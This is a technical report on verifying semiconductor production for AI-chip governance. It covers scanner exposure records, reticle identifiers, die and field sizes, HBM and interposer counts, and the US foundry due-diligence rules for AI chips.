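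The institute's example of a repurposed machine is an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips, which SMIC has been testing for 7 nm and possibly 5 nm. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, identifies the maker as Yuliangsheng, a Chinese start-up, and says yields at 5 nm would be much lower. The example is good evidence that a scanner's design node doesn't limit what a determined fab can make with it, though it doesn't show a gap in export controls, since the scanner is Chinese.

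The institute proposes controls based on measurable properties such as wavelength, numerical aperture, overlay accuracy and immersion. These would be a better way to decide which machines to sell, but an inspector couldn't use them to identify a particular wafer's process node, because a capable scanner can also print older chips.

Cost partly determines how far fabs can go without EUV. The institute cites estimates that SMIC's planned 5 nm process will cost 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. An article on SemiWiki argues that double patterning with DUV offers an easy route from 7 nm to 5 nm, but no further. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) doubts that N+3 can produce large data-centre chips at a reasonable yield. But Patel and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that SMIC had made tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips on N+2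 and N+3. Even if TechInsights is right, a government may be willing to pay for poor yields. An inspector therefore shouldn't clear a wafer just because it has no EUV exposures.

If the fab won't release records for individual wafers, an inspector could still detect a false claim about its node from the average use of its scanners. The institute calculates that one recent immersion scanner can make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. At 54 passes per wafer, as on wafer B, it could process about 44,000 wafers. The inspector could divide the fab's total number of immersion passes by its number of finished wafers. If the average were 54, the fab could hardly be making only 28 nm chips, because those need fewer than 54 exposures on all types of scanner combined.

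## What does a reticle identifier reveal?

Two products on the same process can go through nearly the same exposures with nearly the same settings, but each needs its own reticles. The reticle identifier is therefore the best item in the scanner records for telling products apart. The identifier may be a meaningless string, but an inspector can still use it to match wafers, because wafers that share a full set of reticles carry the same chip. Once the chip on one of those wafers is known, the inspector knows what is on the rest, provided that each identifier always refers to the same pattern.

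### A code at the edge of the plate

A mask shop, the factory that makes reticles, inserts the customer's pattern into a template for the right model of scanner. The template adds alignment marks and a barcode near the plate's outer edges, according to UCSB NanoFab's *Stepper Mask-Making Guidelines (Generic)*. *Product-Proven Binary Masks*, from the mask maker Photronics, describes a reticle with its barcode and titles left in high-contrast chrome, making the code a permanent part of the plate. An older patent, *Exposure apparatus*, describes barcodes on the reticle's case instead. These are weaker evidence of which reticle was used, because they identify only the case the operator loaded.

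T16, a standard for EUV reticles from the industry association SEMI (2005), replaces the barcode with a Data Matrix, a square two-dimensional symbol that includes error correction. The standard specifies the symbol's geometry and position but not the format of the information in it, so a fab can write whatever it likes.

UCSB NanoFab's *ASML 5500 Mask Making Guidelines* lets users choose reticle codes of up to 12 characters and gives the example "DEMISJAN2020", which looks like a name and a month. RIT SMFL's code for a shared alignment reticle, 45024001A226, means nothing to an outsider. UCSB permits 41 different characters, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible 12-character codes, so a fab could assign codes at random without running out.

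A commercial fab with thousands of reticles might prefer codes that combine a product number, a layer number and a revision. No foundry appears to publish such a scheme. The nearest public example is *Mask Layer Numbering*, from GlobalFoundries' design kit for GF180MCU, an old 180 nm process. It assigns mask number 60 to the transistor gates and 80 to the first metal layer, but has no numbers for products or revisions. An optional layer could still give a small clue to the product. Mask 9A, for instance, is only for a version of the process with metal fuses. An inspector with a list like this could name the layer behind each exposure, though the sequence of exposures often shows roughly the same thing.

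### How the fab prevents a wrong exposure

Reticles often have the same size and similar patterns, so people can't reliably tell them apart by eye. Using the wrong one can ruin a whole batch of wafers. The recipe therefore specifies a code, and the scanner reads the code on the reticle.

In an automated fab, the scanner also reports to the fab's central software. SEMI's E109 standard covers this exchange, including verifying reticle identifiers, moving reticles in and out of their pods, and tracking their use. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard* says that the equipment also reports when it allocates a reticle to a batch of wafers, which is close to the record an inspector needs. PDF Solutions, which sells software for the standard, says that fabs processing 300 mm wafers require E109 on equipment that handles reticles. If so, every leading-edge fab should already generate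 this information in a similar form.

The software can also stop a batch from using a certain reticle on a certain machine. *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) describes these restrictions, called "inhibits", at a GlobalFoundries fab.

*Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history* (Haskins and Xia, 2007), a patent from the chip company AMD, proposes an even more convenient source: a database that records the reticle, the machine and the wafers each time an exposure finishes, and optionally the recipe settings. It can also link each reticle to later measurements, including yield. The patent doesn't prove that AMD built the system, but it suggests that a fab has its own reasons to keep the list an inspector would want.

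### Recovering three anonymous products

Suppose an inspector receives a list with columns for wafer, layer and reticle code. The table shows an invented example, arranged by wafer. It covers 12 wafers and four layers, and the codes are random numbers.

| Wafer | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 05 | 31 | 74 | 62 |
| 2 | 05 | 46 | 90 | 27 |
| 3 | 05 | 31 | 18 | 62 |
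| 4 | 05 | 31 | 74 | 62 |
| 5 | 05 | 46 | 90 | 27 |
| 6 | 05 | 83 | 39 | 15 |
| 7 | 05 | 31 | 18 | 62 |
| 8 | 05 | 46 | 90 | 53 |
| 9 | 05 | 31 | 74 | 62 |
| 10 | 05 | 83 | 39 | 15 |
| 11 | 05 | 46 | 90 | 53 |
| 12 | 05 | 31 | 18 | 62 |

The inspector first sets aside reticle 05, which printed on every wafer and probably carries only alignment marks, like RIT's shared reticle. Leaving it in would join all the wafers into one group. The next step is to link any two reticles that printed on the same wafer, and to keep going until no more links appear. Three groups result:

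- 31, 74, 18 and 62, on six wafers;
- 46, 90, 27 and 53, on four wafers; and
- 83, 39 and 15, on two wafers.

The fab therefore seems to be making three products, which take 50%, 33% and 17% of its wafers. The inspector has learned this without knowing what the products are. The method works equally well if the fab replaces each code with a random alias to hide a customer's name, as long as the alias never changes.

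Wafers in the first group alternate between reticles 74 and 18 on layer 2. The two reticles are probably duplicates. Kyaw and colleagues explain that their fab received duplicate reticles for several products, to process more wafers at once and to have a backup if one was damaged. The fab assigns each duplicate to half of its exposure machines. If the inspector's list also named the machine, 74 and 18 would probably never appear with the same machine.

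Reticle 53 is harder to interpret. It replaces 27 from wafer 8 onwards, and 27 does not appear again. The designers may have corrected a wiring error, or the fab may have replaced a worn reticle with an identical one. Wafers 8 and 11 could even carry a different product that shares its first layers with wafers 2 and 5. The codes alone can't show which explanation is correct, but other fab records might. *Method and device for control of the data flow* (Albrecht, Haase and colleagues, 2005) describes a data set for each reticle at the German chipmaker Infineon. The data set includes a release number and is used to reorder the reticle before its service life ends. A replacement with the same release number is probably a copy.

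Haskins and Xia put a typical set in 2007 at 30 to 50 reticles and note that a fab may use several sets for one type of chip. If those sets never share a wafer, they look like separate products. Cadence's *MaskCompose Reticle and Wafer Synthesis Suite*, a tool for laying out reticles, can also put many different circuits on one reticle. A set of such reticles identifies a fixed mixture of chips, so its label has to list all of them.

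Most wafers in a fab are only partway through production, so to compare volumes fairly, the inspector should pick one layer in each set and count the wafers that pass it over the same few months. The inspector can easily match a new wafer to a product the fab has made before, because the wafer's first product-specific reticle is already in a known group.

A product's share of wafers can differ from its share of the fab's work. Suppose the first two products need 40 exposures per wafer and the third needs 80. The third has 17% of the wafers but takes 160 of the 560 exposures, or 29%. An agreement that limits scanner capacity would need the share of exposures, while one that limits the number of chips would need the number of wafers and the number of dies on each.

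### Where a group gets its label

The fab could declare what each group is. This takes little effort, but inspectors can't rely on the declaration alone because their job is to check it. Even an unverified declaration constrains the fab more when it covers a whole group than when it covers a single wafer. If the fab says the first group in the example is a phone processor, it has made a claim about half of its production, which inspectors can compare with the customer's sales.

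A register would help make the declarations complete. Before using a new reticle set, the fab would enter each reticle's code and layer, along with the declared product. The inspector could then search the scanner logs for codes that aren't in the register. Fabs seem to have most of the necessary data already. For example, the patent application *System and method providing control of reticle stocking and sorting* describes moving reticles in and out of storage according to orders for the products they make, which requires software that links each reticle to its product. The register would need frequent updates, because duplicates and replacements for worn reticles have new codes even though the product is the same.

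New reticle sets should be rare enough for inspectors to examine each one. In 2007, Haskins and Xia put the cost of a modern reticle at $25,000 to $75,000, so a set of 30 to 50 would have cost $0.75 million to $3.75 million. A fab with 4,000 reticles and 80 per set would have only about 50 sets, even if it made tens of thousands of wafers a month.

Mask-shop records are a useful check on the register because another company may hold them. The Taiwanese foundry UMC, for example, says in *Mask Service* that it buys masks from selected suppliers. SEMI's P10 standard, which SEMI now lists as inactive but still valid for use, defines a format for mask orders and for the test results that the mask shop sends back. *The guideline of reticle data management* (Miyazaki, Iriki and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar effort to standardise the data that passes from designers to mask makers. An inspector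 could compare the number of reticles ordered with the number of codes in the scanner log, and ask about any code that has no matching order.

Some of these records reveal much more than others. The order data that Albrecht and colleagues describe include the chip's layout. A certificate of conformance is safer. Haskins and Xia explain that the mask shop uses it to list the tests a reticle passed on certain features the designers selected. It would confirm that the shop made the reticle to order, but neither the certificate nor the mask shop necessarily identifies the chip's purpose. The records are also less independent if the chipmaker owns the mask shop, as Intel did in the arrangement Dayal, Bergmann and Sanchez (2003) describe in *Implementation of high-resolution reticle inspection in wafer fabs*.

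The strongest label for a reticle set comes from one authenticated sample chip. The inspector picks a finished wafer, looks up its reticle codes and keeps the wafer under seal until a laboratory has taken a chip from it. The laboratory could tear the chip down, or package it and measure its performance. Measuring performance reveals much less of the circuit, and the results can be compared directly with the performance thresholds in export controls, but the laboratory would need the customer's help to run an unfamiliar chip.

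The label then applies to every other wafer with the same set, including wafers that left the fab months ago. In the example, sampling wafers 1, 2 and 6 would be enough to label 10 of the 12 wafers. Wafers 8 and 11 would need an explanation of reticle 53 or a sample of their own. Sampling is slow for a new product because the inspector has to wait for the first finished chips. The fab would have to declare the product at the start and let the inspector confirm it later.

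### Does the code belong to the pattern?

Anything inferred from a reticle identifier depends on the code matching the reticle's pattern, which the scanner doesn't normally check. It reads the code at the edge of the reticle and exposes the pattern in the middle. If a mask shop printed the same code on a reticle with a different pattern, the log would look the same.

A recorded reticle identifier can be wrong even in an honest fab. Samsung Electronics' *Reticle discerning device, exposure equipment comprising the same and exposure method* (2010) warns that a defective, dirty or partly erased barcode can make the reader misidentify a reticle. The patent proposes photographing the pattern before exposure and comparing it with a stored image, which would check that the code matched the pattern each time the scanner loaded a reticle.

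Fabs already inspect reticles for dirt and damage. Dayal and colleagues describe fabs that did so when reticles arrived and again at intervals, and that sent images of defects back to the mask shop when necessary. KLA, an American equipment maker, sells inspection machines to both mask shops and fabs. An inspector could therefore ask for a pattern check without requiring the fab to invent a new process. However, a complete, sharp image of every reticle would reveal the chip's design. Even test patterns can raise this problem. According to UCSB NanoFab's *ASML Stepper 3*, the fab can't share the full design file for one of its shared reticles because some patterns are proprietary to the person who designed them.

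A sample chip makes the task easier because it shows what a set of reticles printed on one occasion. After that, the inspector only has to establish that the patterns haven't changed. Doing so doesn't require the design file, and some methods reveal very little about the design.

| Check | What a match shows | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reticle against the design file | The reticle carries that design | The whole design |
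| One die against another on the same reticle | The two dies are alike, whatever they are | The image, if the fab shares it |
| Whole reticle against an earlier image, inside a sealed machine | The pattern hasn't changed | Yes or no |
| A few small areas against earlier images | The pattern is very probably the same | Fragments of the circuit |
| Placement errors against earlier measurements | It is probably the same plate | Positions of selected marks |
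| Flaws in the blank against an earlier map | It is probably the same plate | Almost nothing of the circuit |

Comparing two dies on the same reticle is a standard way to find defects, but it is useless for binding because any product would pass. The sealed comparison is probably the best option if both sides can trust the machine. The machine would have to compare the images themselves and allow for small differences. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint wouldn't work because two photographs of the same reticle are never identical in every pixel.

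Checking small areas needs less trust in special equipment. If the inspector chooses 20 random squares on the wafer, each 10 by 10 micrometres, together they reveal about two millionths of a full exposure field. Two products on the same process share some patterns, such as memory cells. If half of the squares would look the same on either product, the chance that all 20 match on the wrong reticle is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The check would have an 82% chance of missing a revision that altered 1% of the area, but a change that small is unlikely to turn a phone processor into an accelerator.

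Signatures of the plate itself would reveal even less. *Reticle specific compensations to meet production overlay requirements* (Rogoff, Hong and colleagues, 1994) describes a stepper that reads a reticle's barcode and applies stored corrections for that plate's errors in magnification, rotation and position. These few numbers probably wouldn't identify one plate among thousands, but KLA's equipment can measure placement errors at many points, which should be much more distinctive. KLA also advertises that it can accurately locate defects in the blank, the unpatterned plate from which a mask shop makes an EUV reticle. A map of those defects could also identify the plate. Both methods identify the plate rather than the pattern, so someone has to connect the two once, for example through a sample chip. After that, the mask shop can't easily write a different circuit on the same plate.

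The inspector also doesn't need to check every reticle. A chip's wires, contacts and transistors have to line up, so changing one product into another means changing most of the reticles in the set. If 60 of the 80 reticles in a set were for a different product, checking three at random would miss all 60 only 1.4% of the time. The best times to check are when a new code appears and when a reticle returns from cleaning or repair outside the fab, because the scanner and storage logs can't show what happened to it while it was away.

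## Can field size and die layout tell an AI accelerator from other chips?

A very large die is good evidence that a wafer carries AI accelerators, because few other products need dies close to the largest size that a scanner can print. Designers can also build an accelerator out of many small dies, so a small die is poor evidence against one. The inspector first has to determine the die size, which the scanner record may not include. A scanner only needs the size of the exposure field, and a field can hold one accelerator or a block of phone processors.

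### What marks a finished AI chip

In the notes to its draft treaty, MIRI says AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because current AI chips have a large HBM capacity and specialised parts for multiplying matrices. Both are easy to find in a finished chip. For the H100, NVIDIA (2022) lists 80 GB of HBM in five stacks and 528 matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores. A laboratory can also examine a chip directly. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* studies a die from the H100's successor, taken from a server.

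The exposure record of a logic wafer shows neither high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nor matrix units. Memory makers produce HBM on separate wafers, and it joins the processor only during packaging, after the scanner has exposed the logic wafer. The matrix units are on the logic wafer, but the scanner prints them in the same scan as everything else in the field, so an inspector would need an image of the reticle or the die to see them. The inspector would then have to judge how much of the die they occupy, because phone processors and gaming graphics processors (GPUs) have matrix units too.

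MIRI calls the two features a snapshot and expects chip designs to change. That claim is reasonable for an inspector who has the finished chip, but an inspector with only scanner records has to work from field geometry.

### The largest field

The largest field on a standard scanner, whether immersion DUV or EUV, is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?* attributes this limit to the size of the six-inch (152 mm) square reticle and the lens's fourfold reduction. A full field therefore takes up 104 by 132 mm of the reticle. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, treat the field limit as the maximum die size.

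Two dies fit in one field only if each is smaller than 429 mm², so a larger die always has a field to itself. Smaller dies usually share a field. The reticle normally carries as many copies as will fit, because a scanner finishes a wafer faster when it makes fewer exposures.

As a result, field size alone is weak evidence of die size. A field of 20 by 30 mm could hold one 600 mm² die, or six phone processors of 100 mm² each in two columns and three rows. It leaves 6 mm of the scanner's maximum field width and 3 mm of its maximum height unused. If the fab fits in as many dies as it can, all in the same orientation, and we ignore the streets between them, each die must be wider than 6 mm and taller than 3 mm, because otherwise another column or row would fit. That still allows one to three columns and one to nine rows, which gives 27 possible layouts, with die areas from about 22 to 600 mm².

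A smaller field narrows the range more. In a field of 18 by 18 mm, each die must be wider than 8 mm and taller than 15 mm, which leaves only one die of 324 mm² or two of 162 mm². A field of 25 by 32 mm rules out almost nothing, yet the largest accelerators need a field of about that size, and a fab would also prefer it for its phone chips.

### Finding the edges of the dies

The most direct evidence in the recipe is the number of dies per cell, but an honest user may leave that at 1.

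Overlay measurements may be more reliable. Fabs usually put their measurement marks in the streets to save space on the chip. If the metrology data give each mark's position, and many marks lie on straight lines across the middle of the field, those lines are probably streets. A field with one large die has streets only around its edge. The fab may then put some extra marks inside the die, but it has no reason to arrange them in lines that divide the field into equal rectangles.

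The fields at the edge of the wafer give a weaker clue. A field that hangs partly over the edge can still contain several complete phone processors, so it is worth printing. If the field holds a single die, a partial field produces nothing to sell. A wafer with no partial fields therefore suggests large dies. Partial fields don't rule out large dies, because a fab may print them anyway to keep etching and polishing uniform near the edge.

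Die size is easiest to learn from sources outside lithography. As Wong and colleagues describe, test equipment checks every chip that comes off the line, so the tester needs a map of the dies on each wafer. An inspector who can look at a finished wafer can measure the dies without the map, because the streets between them are visible and a ruler is accurate enough to tell 100 mm² from 800 mm².

### Which products have large dies?

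The table compares accelerators with other chips that an inspector might confuse with them. The last column leaves out memory. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Chip | Use | Area of each die (mm²) | Process | Logic dies per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | AI accelerator | 826 | 7 nm | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 | AI accelerator | 814 | 5 nm family | 1 |
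| Nvidia B200 | AI accelerator | Over 800, estimate | 5 nm family | 2 |
| Nvidia Rubin | AI accelerator | About 800 | 3 nm | 2 |
| Google TPU v4 | AI accelerator | Under 600 | 7 nm | 1 |
| Google's largest processors | AI accelerator | About 800 | Not given | Not given |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | AI accelerator | About 665, estimate | 7 nm class | 2 |
| AMD MI300X | AI accelerator | About 115 (compute) and 370 (base) | 5 nm and 6 nm | 8 and 4 |
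| Cerebras WSE-3 | AI accelerator | 46,225 | 5 nm | A whole wafer |
| Nvidia GB202 | Gaming and workstation GPU | About 750 | 5 nm family | 1 |
| Nvidia AD102 | Gaming and data-centre GPU | 609 | 5 nm family | 1 |
| Fujitsu SPARC64 XII | Server processor | 795 | 20 nm | 1 |
| IBM z15 | Mainframe processor | 696 | 14 nm | 1 |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | Server processor | About 400 | 7 nm class | 4 |
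| AMD EPYC Genoa | Server processor | 72 (cores) and 397 (input and output) | 5 nm and 6 nm | 12 and 1 |
| Intel Stratix 10 GX 10M | FPGA | About 700 | 14 nm | 2 |
| Nvidia NVSwitch, third generation | Network switch | 294 | 5 nm family | 1 |
| Apple M1 Max | Laptop processor | 420 | 5 nm | 1 |
| Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Phone processor | 126 | 3 nm | 1 |

The A100's area comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, and the H100's comes from Nvidia. Nvidia hasn't disclosed the B200's die size, but AnandTech inferred it in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* from the company's description of the dies as "reticle-sized". The figure for Rubin comes from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), and the figure for Google's largest processors comes from The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger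 masks*. The area of GB202 comes from a personal blog, Sweaty Spice's *The Reticle Limit*. The area of Huawei's dies is an outside estimate because Huawei hasn't published one.

Nvidia was already building dies near the size limit before the A100. Wccftech lists 815 mm² for the V100, the accelerator that preceded it, and 551 to 610 mm² for the three generations before that. Hutcheson (2025) writes in *The Nvidia versus AMD AI Chiplet Battle* that Nvidia accepts the cost of such dies because it designs for maximum performance, while AMD uses smaller dies to save money. Die size therefore depends on a company's strategy as well as the chip's purpose.

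Several other chips are as large as accelerators, but some of them use older processes. The Fujitsu, IBM and Intel FPGA dies all measure about 700 mm² or more and use processes of 14 nm or older. An inspector who has already placed a wafer in the 5 nm class from its exposures can rule them out. A 5 nm-class die above 700 mm² is probably an accelerator, a top gaming GPU or a large network switch.

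Switch chips can be harder to tell from accelerators than the 294 mm² NVSwitch is. Nvidia's Spectrum-4, an Ethernet switch chip, has 100 billion transistors and is made on the same TSMC process as the H100, which has 80 billion. At the H100's density, Spectrum-4 would need about 1,020 mm², which is more than a field can hold, so Nvidia must have either packed the transistors more tightly or divided them among several dies. Either way, Spectrum-4 wafers could easily look like accelerator wafers.

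Many of these switches are installed in the same data centres as the accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* counts seven kinds of chip in one AI system, three of which handle the main computing work: the Rubin GPU, the Vera server processor and the Groq 3 chip. An agreement would have to specify which of the seven it covers before an inspector could count a switch wafer as a mistake.

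### The gaming GPU problem

Nvidia's GB202 is the hardest chip to tell from an AI accelerator. According to Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, Nvidia uses the die in both the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB. Both cards use GDDR7, ordinary graphics memory, so they would fail MIRI's HBM test.

These cards are still quite capable of AI work. Lynskey puts each one at about 3 petaflops (3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 9 for a B200. But the B200 contains two dies, so one GB202 die does about two-thirds as much of this arithmetic as one B200 die. The B200 has a much larger advantage in memory bandwidth, with more than four times as much, and bandwidth matters a great deal for large language models.

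Whether a GB202 wafer is a false alarm depends on the agreement's definitions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that most ordinary processors and GPUs made for use outside data centres aren't yet powerful enough to need monitoring, but that states will have to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve. This leaves open whether the largest gaming GPUs would need monitoring. MIRI's *Article II*, which contains the draft treaty's definitions, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each worth 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Die area gives only a rough estimate of a chip's capacity.

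If the agreement exempts gaming cards but covers workstation cards, field geometry can't help at all, as with the AD102 die.

### Small dies and wafer-sized chips

A chiplet is a small die packaged with others to act as a single processor. AMD's MI300X stacks eight compute chiplets of about 115 mm² each on four larger base dies. Each compute chiplet is about the size of a phone processor, so several fit in one field. An inspector who looked only for large dies would miss the wafers that carry these chiplets.

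Wong and colleagues report that AMD's newer MI455X has 320 billion transistors spread over 12 logic dies, some made on a 2 nm process and some on 3 nm. That averages 27 billion per die, although the dies probably vary a lot. The Snapdragon phone processor in the table has 24 billion. Counting the transistors on one die would therefore be no better than measuring its area for telling an AI accelerator from other chips.

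Chiplets also spread a single accelerator across several production lines. Intel's Ponte Vecchio, a data-centre GPU, has 47 active dies made on five processes. Wong and colleagues add that it arrived years late and fell far short of its original performance targets, so splitting a chip this far is evidently difficult. A dozen dies seems more manageable, and a company that wanted to avoid large dies could follow the precedent of AMD's designs.

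The number of wiring layers may help identify AI accelerators when the dies are small. Wong and colleagues give a range from 10 layers in a low-cost phone chip to 19 in a high-performance AI processor. At two or more exposures per layer, the nine extra layers add at least 18 exposures, which the inspector can see without knowing the die size. However, server processors and gaming GPUs probably have many wiring layers too, and an expensive phone processor may have more than 10. Many wiring layers would therefore justify a closer look at a wafer of small dies but wouldn't be enough to classify it.

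The WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, is a single square chip, 215 mm on each side. It takes up most of a wafer and has 54 times the area of the largest field. TSMC prints it with a standard scanner as a grid of 84 identical blocks of about 550 mm² each, and adds wires across the streets between them.

In the scanner record, this wafer would look much like one with 84 ordinary large dies. An inspector would probably classify it correctly as an accelerator wafer but overestimate the number of chips by a factor of 84. The wires between blocks might reveal that it is a single chip. If the fab prints them with fields that overlap their neighbours, or on a grid shifted to cover the streets, the logged positions would be very unusual for a wafer meant to be cut up.

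Anyone enforcing a limit on the number of chips has to account for how many dies each product uses. A hundred good dies make 100 H100s, 50 B200s or, if the dies are compute chiplets, 12 MI300Xs.

### How far should a large die change the inspector's mind?

An invented example shows how much identifying accelerators by layout depends on the popularity of chiplets. Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers, 30% of which carry accelerators, and the inspector can see the die boundaries. Each field holds a single large die on 70% of the accelerator wafers and 5% of the others.

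Of the 300 accelerator wafers, 210 have a large die, as do 35 of the other 700 wafers. The probability that a wafer with a large die is an accelerator wafer is therefore 210 ÷ 245, or 86%. For a wafer without a large die, it is 90 ÷ 755, or 12%. Either result changes the inspector's estimate substantially from the initial 30%.

If more designers copy AMD and the large die appears on only 20% of accelerator wafers, finding one still raises the probability that a wafer holds accelerators from 30% to 63%. Not finding one lowers it only to 27%, so a wafer of small dies is still almost as likely to hold accelerators as it was before the inspection.

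The fab's mix of other products also matters. If it makes many gaming GPUs, large dies might appear on 30% of its non-accelerator wafers instead of 5%.

| Accelerator wafers with a large die | Other wafers with a large die | Probability of an accelerator if there is a large die | Probability if there isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 86% | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 16% |

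The inspector can combine die size with other evidence. For example, a wafer from the second row with no large die might have an unusually high number of wiring layers. If 80% of small-die accelerator wafers have that many, and only 20% of other small-die wafers do, the probability that the wafer holds accelerators rises from 27% to 59%. These percentages are also invented, and real values would have to come from the fab's own mix of products. An inspector could estimate them by opening a sample of chips from each reticle set, but that would already identify those wafers better than die size can.

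### Half-sized fields on high-NA scanners

High-NA EUV scanners could make large dies easier to recognise or less common. Their lenses shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, which halves the field to 26 by 16.5 mm (429 mm²). More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* notes that a die as large as a standard field needs two exposures, which the fab stitches together.

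The two halves of a stitched die have different patterns, so the log for a stitched layer should contain two reticles, or two images on one reticle, that alternate between neighbouring fields. A product with small dies can use the same image in every field. An inspector who found the images alternating could be almost certain that the die was too big for a half-sized field, without knowing anything about streets or dies per cell.

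This clue isn't much use yet. ASML (2026) and Intel report volume production with high-NA scanners, but only for certain layers of some Panther Lake processors, which are much smaller than an H100. According to Euronext, TSMC plans to use the machines for high-volume production from 2030, while Samsung and SK Hynix aim to use them for DRAM by 2028. The first big accelerators with stitched layers may therefore be several years away.

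Designers may also avoid stitching. A Synopsys engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering says that a 2 nm placement error between the two reticles changes the size of features at the join by at least 10%. Keeping all circuits away from the join could reduce a single-core design's speed by 3% in the worst case, although another Synopsys team reduced the performance loss to about 0.2% by rearranging the layout. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel and ASML see no overlay penalty from stitching, but says it is unclear whether chip designers will accept a stitched die. Those who refuse could divide their accelerators into dies that fit the smaller field, which would bring the example above closer to its second row.

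A bigger reticle would remove this clue, because High-NA machines could then print an 800 mm² die in one exposure. ASML and TSMC have announced a plan for 12-inch reticles, with a pilot line by 2031 and production-ready scanners by 2033 (ASML, 2026).

### Can memory production fill the gap?

HBM is a better sign of an accelerator than die size, but it is made on a different wafer, usually in a different company's fab. According to MIRI, two or three companies dominate HBM production. An inspector can use their output to estimate how many logic wafers should carry accelerators, but not to identify which ones do.

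For example, NVIDIA gives Rubin up to 288 GB of HBM, in stacks of 12 memory dies. If each memory die holds 3 GB, each package has eight stacks. Suppose the memory makers deliver eight million of these stacks in a year. That is enough for one million Rubin packages, which need two million large logic dies. At 40 good dies per wafer, the foundry must have processed about 50,000 wafers. If it declared only 30,000, either somebody is stockpiling memory or the inspector hasn't found all the accelerator wafers. The delivery and yield figures are invented, but the method would work with real ones and needs no information about the circuit.

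The sum would need adjusting for other uses of HBM, since some FPGAs have it, as does Fujitsu's A64FX, a supercomputer processor. The count would also miss accelerators that don't use HBM. The WSE-3 keeps its working memory on the wafer itself, Groq's first AI chip had no HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000 uses graphics memory.

The base die of an HBM stack, which sits under the memory dies and handles communication with the processor, may be made in a logic fab. TSMC has agreed to make base dies for SK Hynix, and Notebookcheck reports that Rubin's memory has customised base dies. If an inspector can identify the reticle sets for these dies, they can count the wafers that used them in the scanner records to get another estimate of HBM output.

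### Interposers and packaging

In most accelerators, the logic and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that connects them. Notebookcheck puts Nvidia's current Blackwell design at 3.3 fields and Rubin's at 4, which would be about 2,800 and 3,400 mm², although Semiconductor Engineering writes that an interposer must fit within a standard field. Manufacturers get past the one-field limit by stitching several exposures together or by using small silicon bridges inside a larger layer of another material.

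A stitched silicon interposer should be easy to recognise from scanner records. Its wafer goes through only a few coarse exposures because it has no transistors, and neighbouring fields use different patterns that join up. Silicon bridges are harder to spot because each one is an ordinary small die. Rubin's packaging, TSMC's CoWoS-L, uses bridges, so the most distinctive record, that of a stitched interposer, may be missing for the newest accelerators.

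Interposers are also less specific to AI accelerators than HBM is. FPGA makers have used them for years to join several logic dies, with or without stacked memory. A country that produces many interposers probably makes accelerators, but the inspector can't count each interposer as one accelerator.

The packaging plant combines the logic die, the memory and the interposer. If its records link each package to the batches that went into it, an inspector can start from a package with HBM and trace the logic die back to its wafer. This is much stronger evidence than field size, and the inspector can extend it to later wafers made with the same reticle set.

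## How have export rules and foundries decided which wafers are AI chips?

US export officials already ask foundries to separate possible AI chips from other advanced chips. Under a January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip. To clear the chip, the foundry needs evidence about the product from the chip's designer or from whoever packages it. The rule doesn't use scanner records, although they could help check some of this evidence.

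### A performance limit that foundries can't measure

The controls define AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, roughly TPP per square millimetre of die, is at least 5.92. Nvidia's H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,840, or about 19 per square millimetre.

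Nobody can measure a chip's performance on an unfinished wafer, so from October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries a mix of features to treat as a warning sign, namely more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same product. BIS explains in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that this wasn't enough, because some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die just below the transistor threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

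BIS notes that a foundry's contracts may forbid it to analyse a chip's design file, and that performance can be hard to assess even from the file. This should make an inspector cautious about scanner records, which contain far less about the circuit. BIS decided to rely on two things that companies can verify: the node, which the foundry knows immediately, and the transistor count, which the foundry can establish together with the packaging company.

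### Who can rebut the presumption?

The presumption covers logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. Only foundries and outsourced packaging and test companies must treat these chips as exceeding the performance limit and as intended for data centres. They need a licence to ship the chips anywhere in the world unless they can rebut the presumption, and the original rule gave them three ways to do that.

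| Who vouches for the chip | What they attest | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | TPP and performance density outside the controlled range | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as authorised |
| The foundry | Transistor count of the finished package | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China |
| The packaging company | Transistor count of the finished package | BIS has approved the company |

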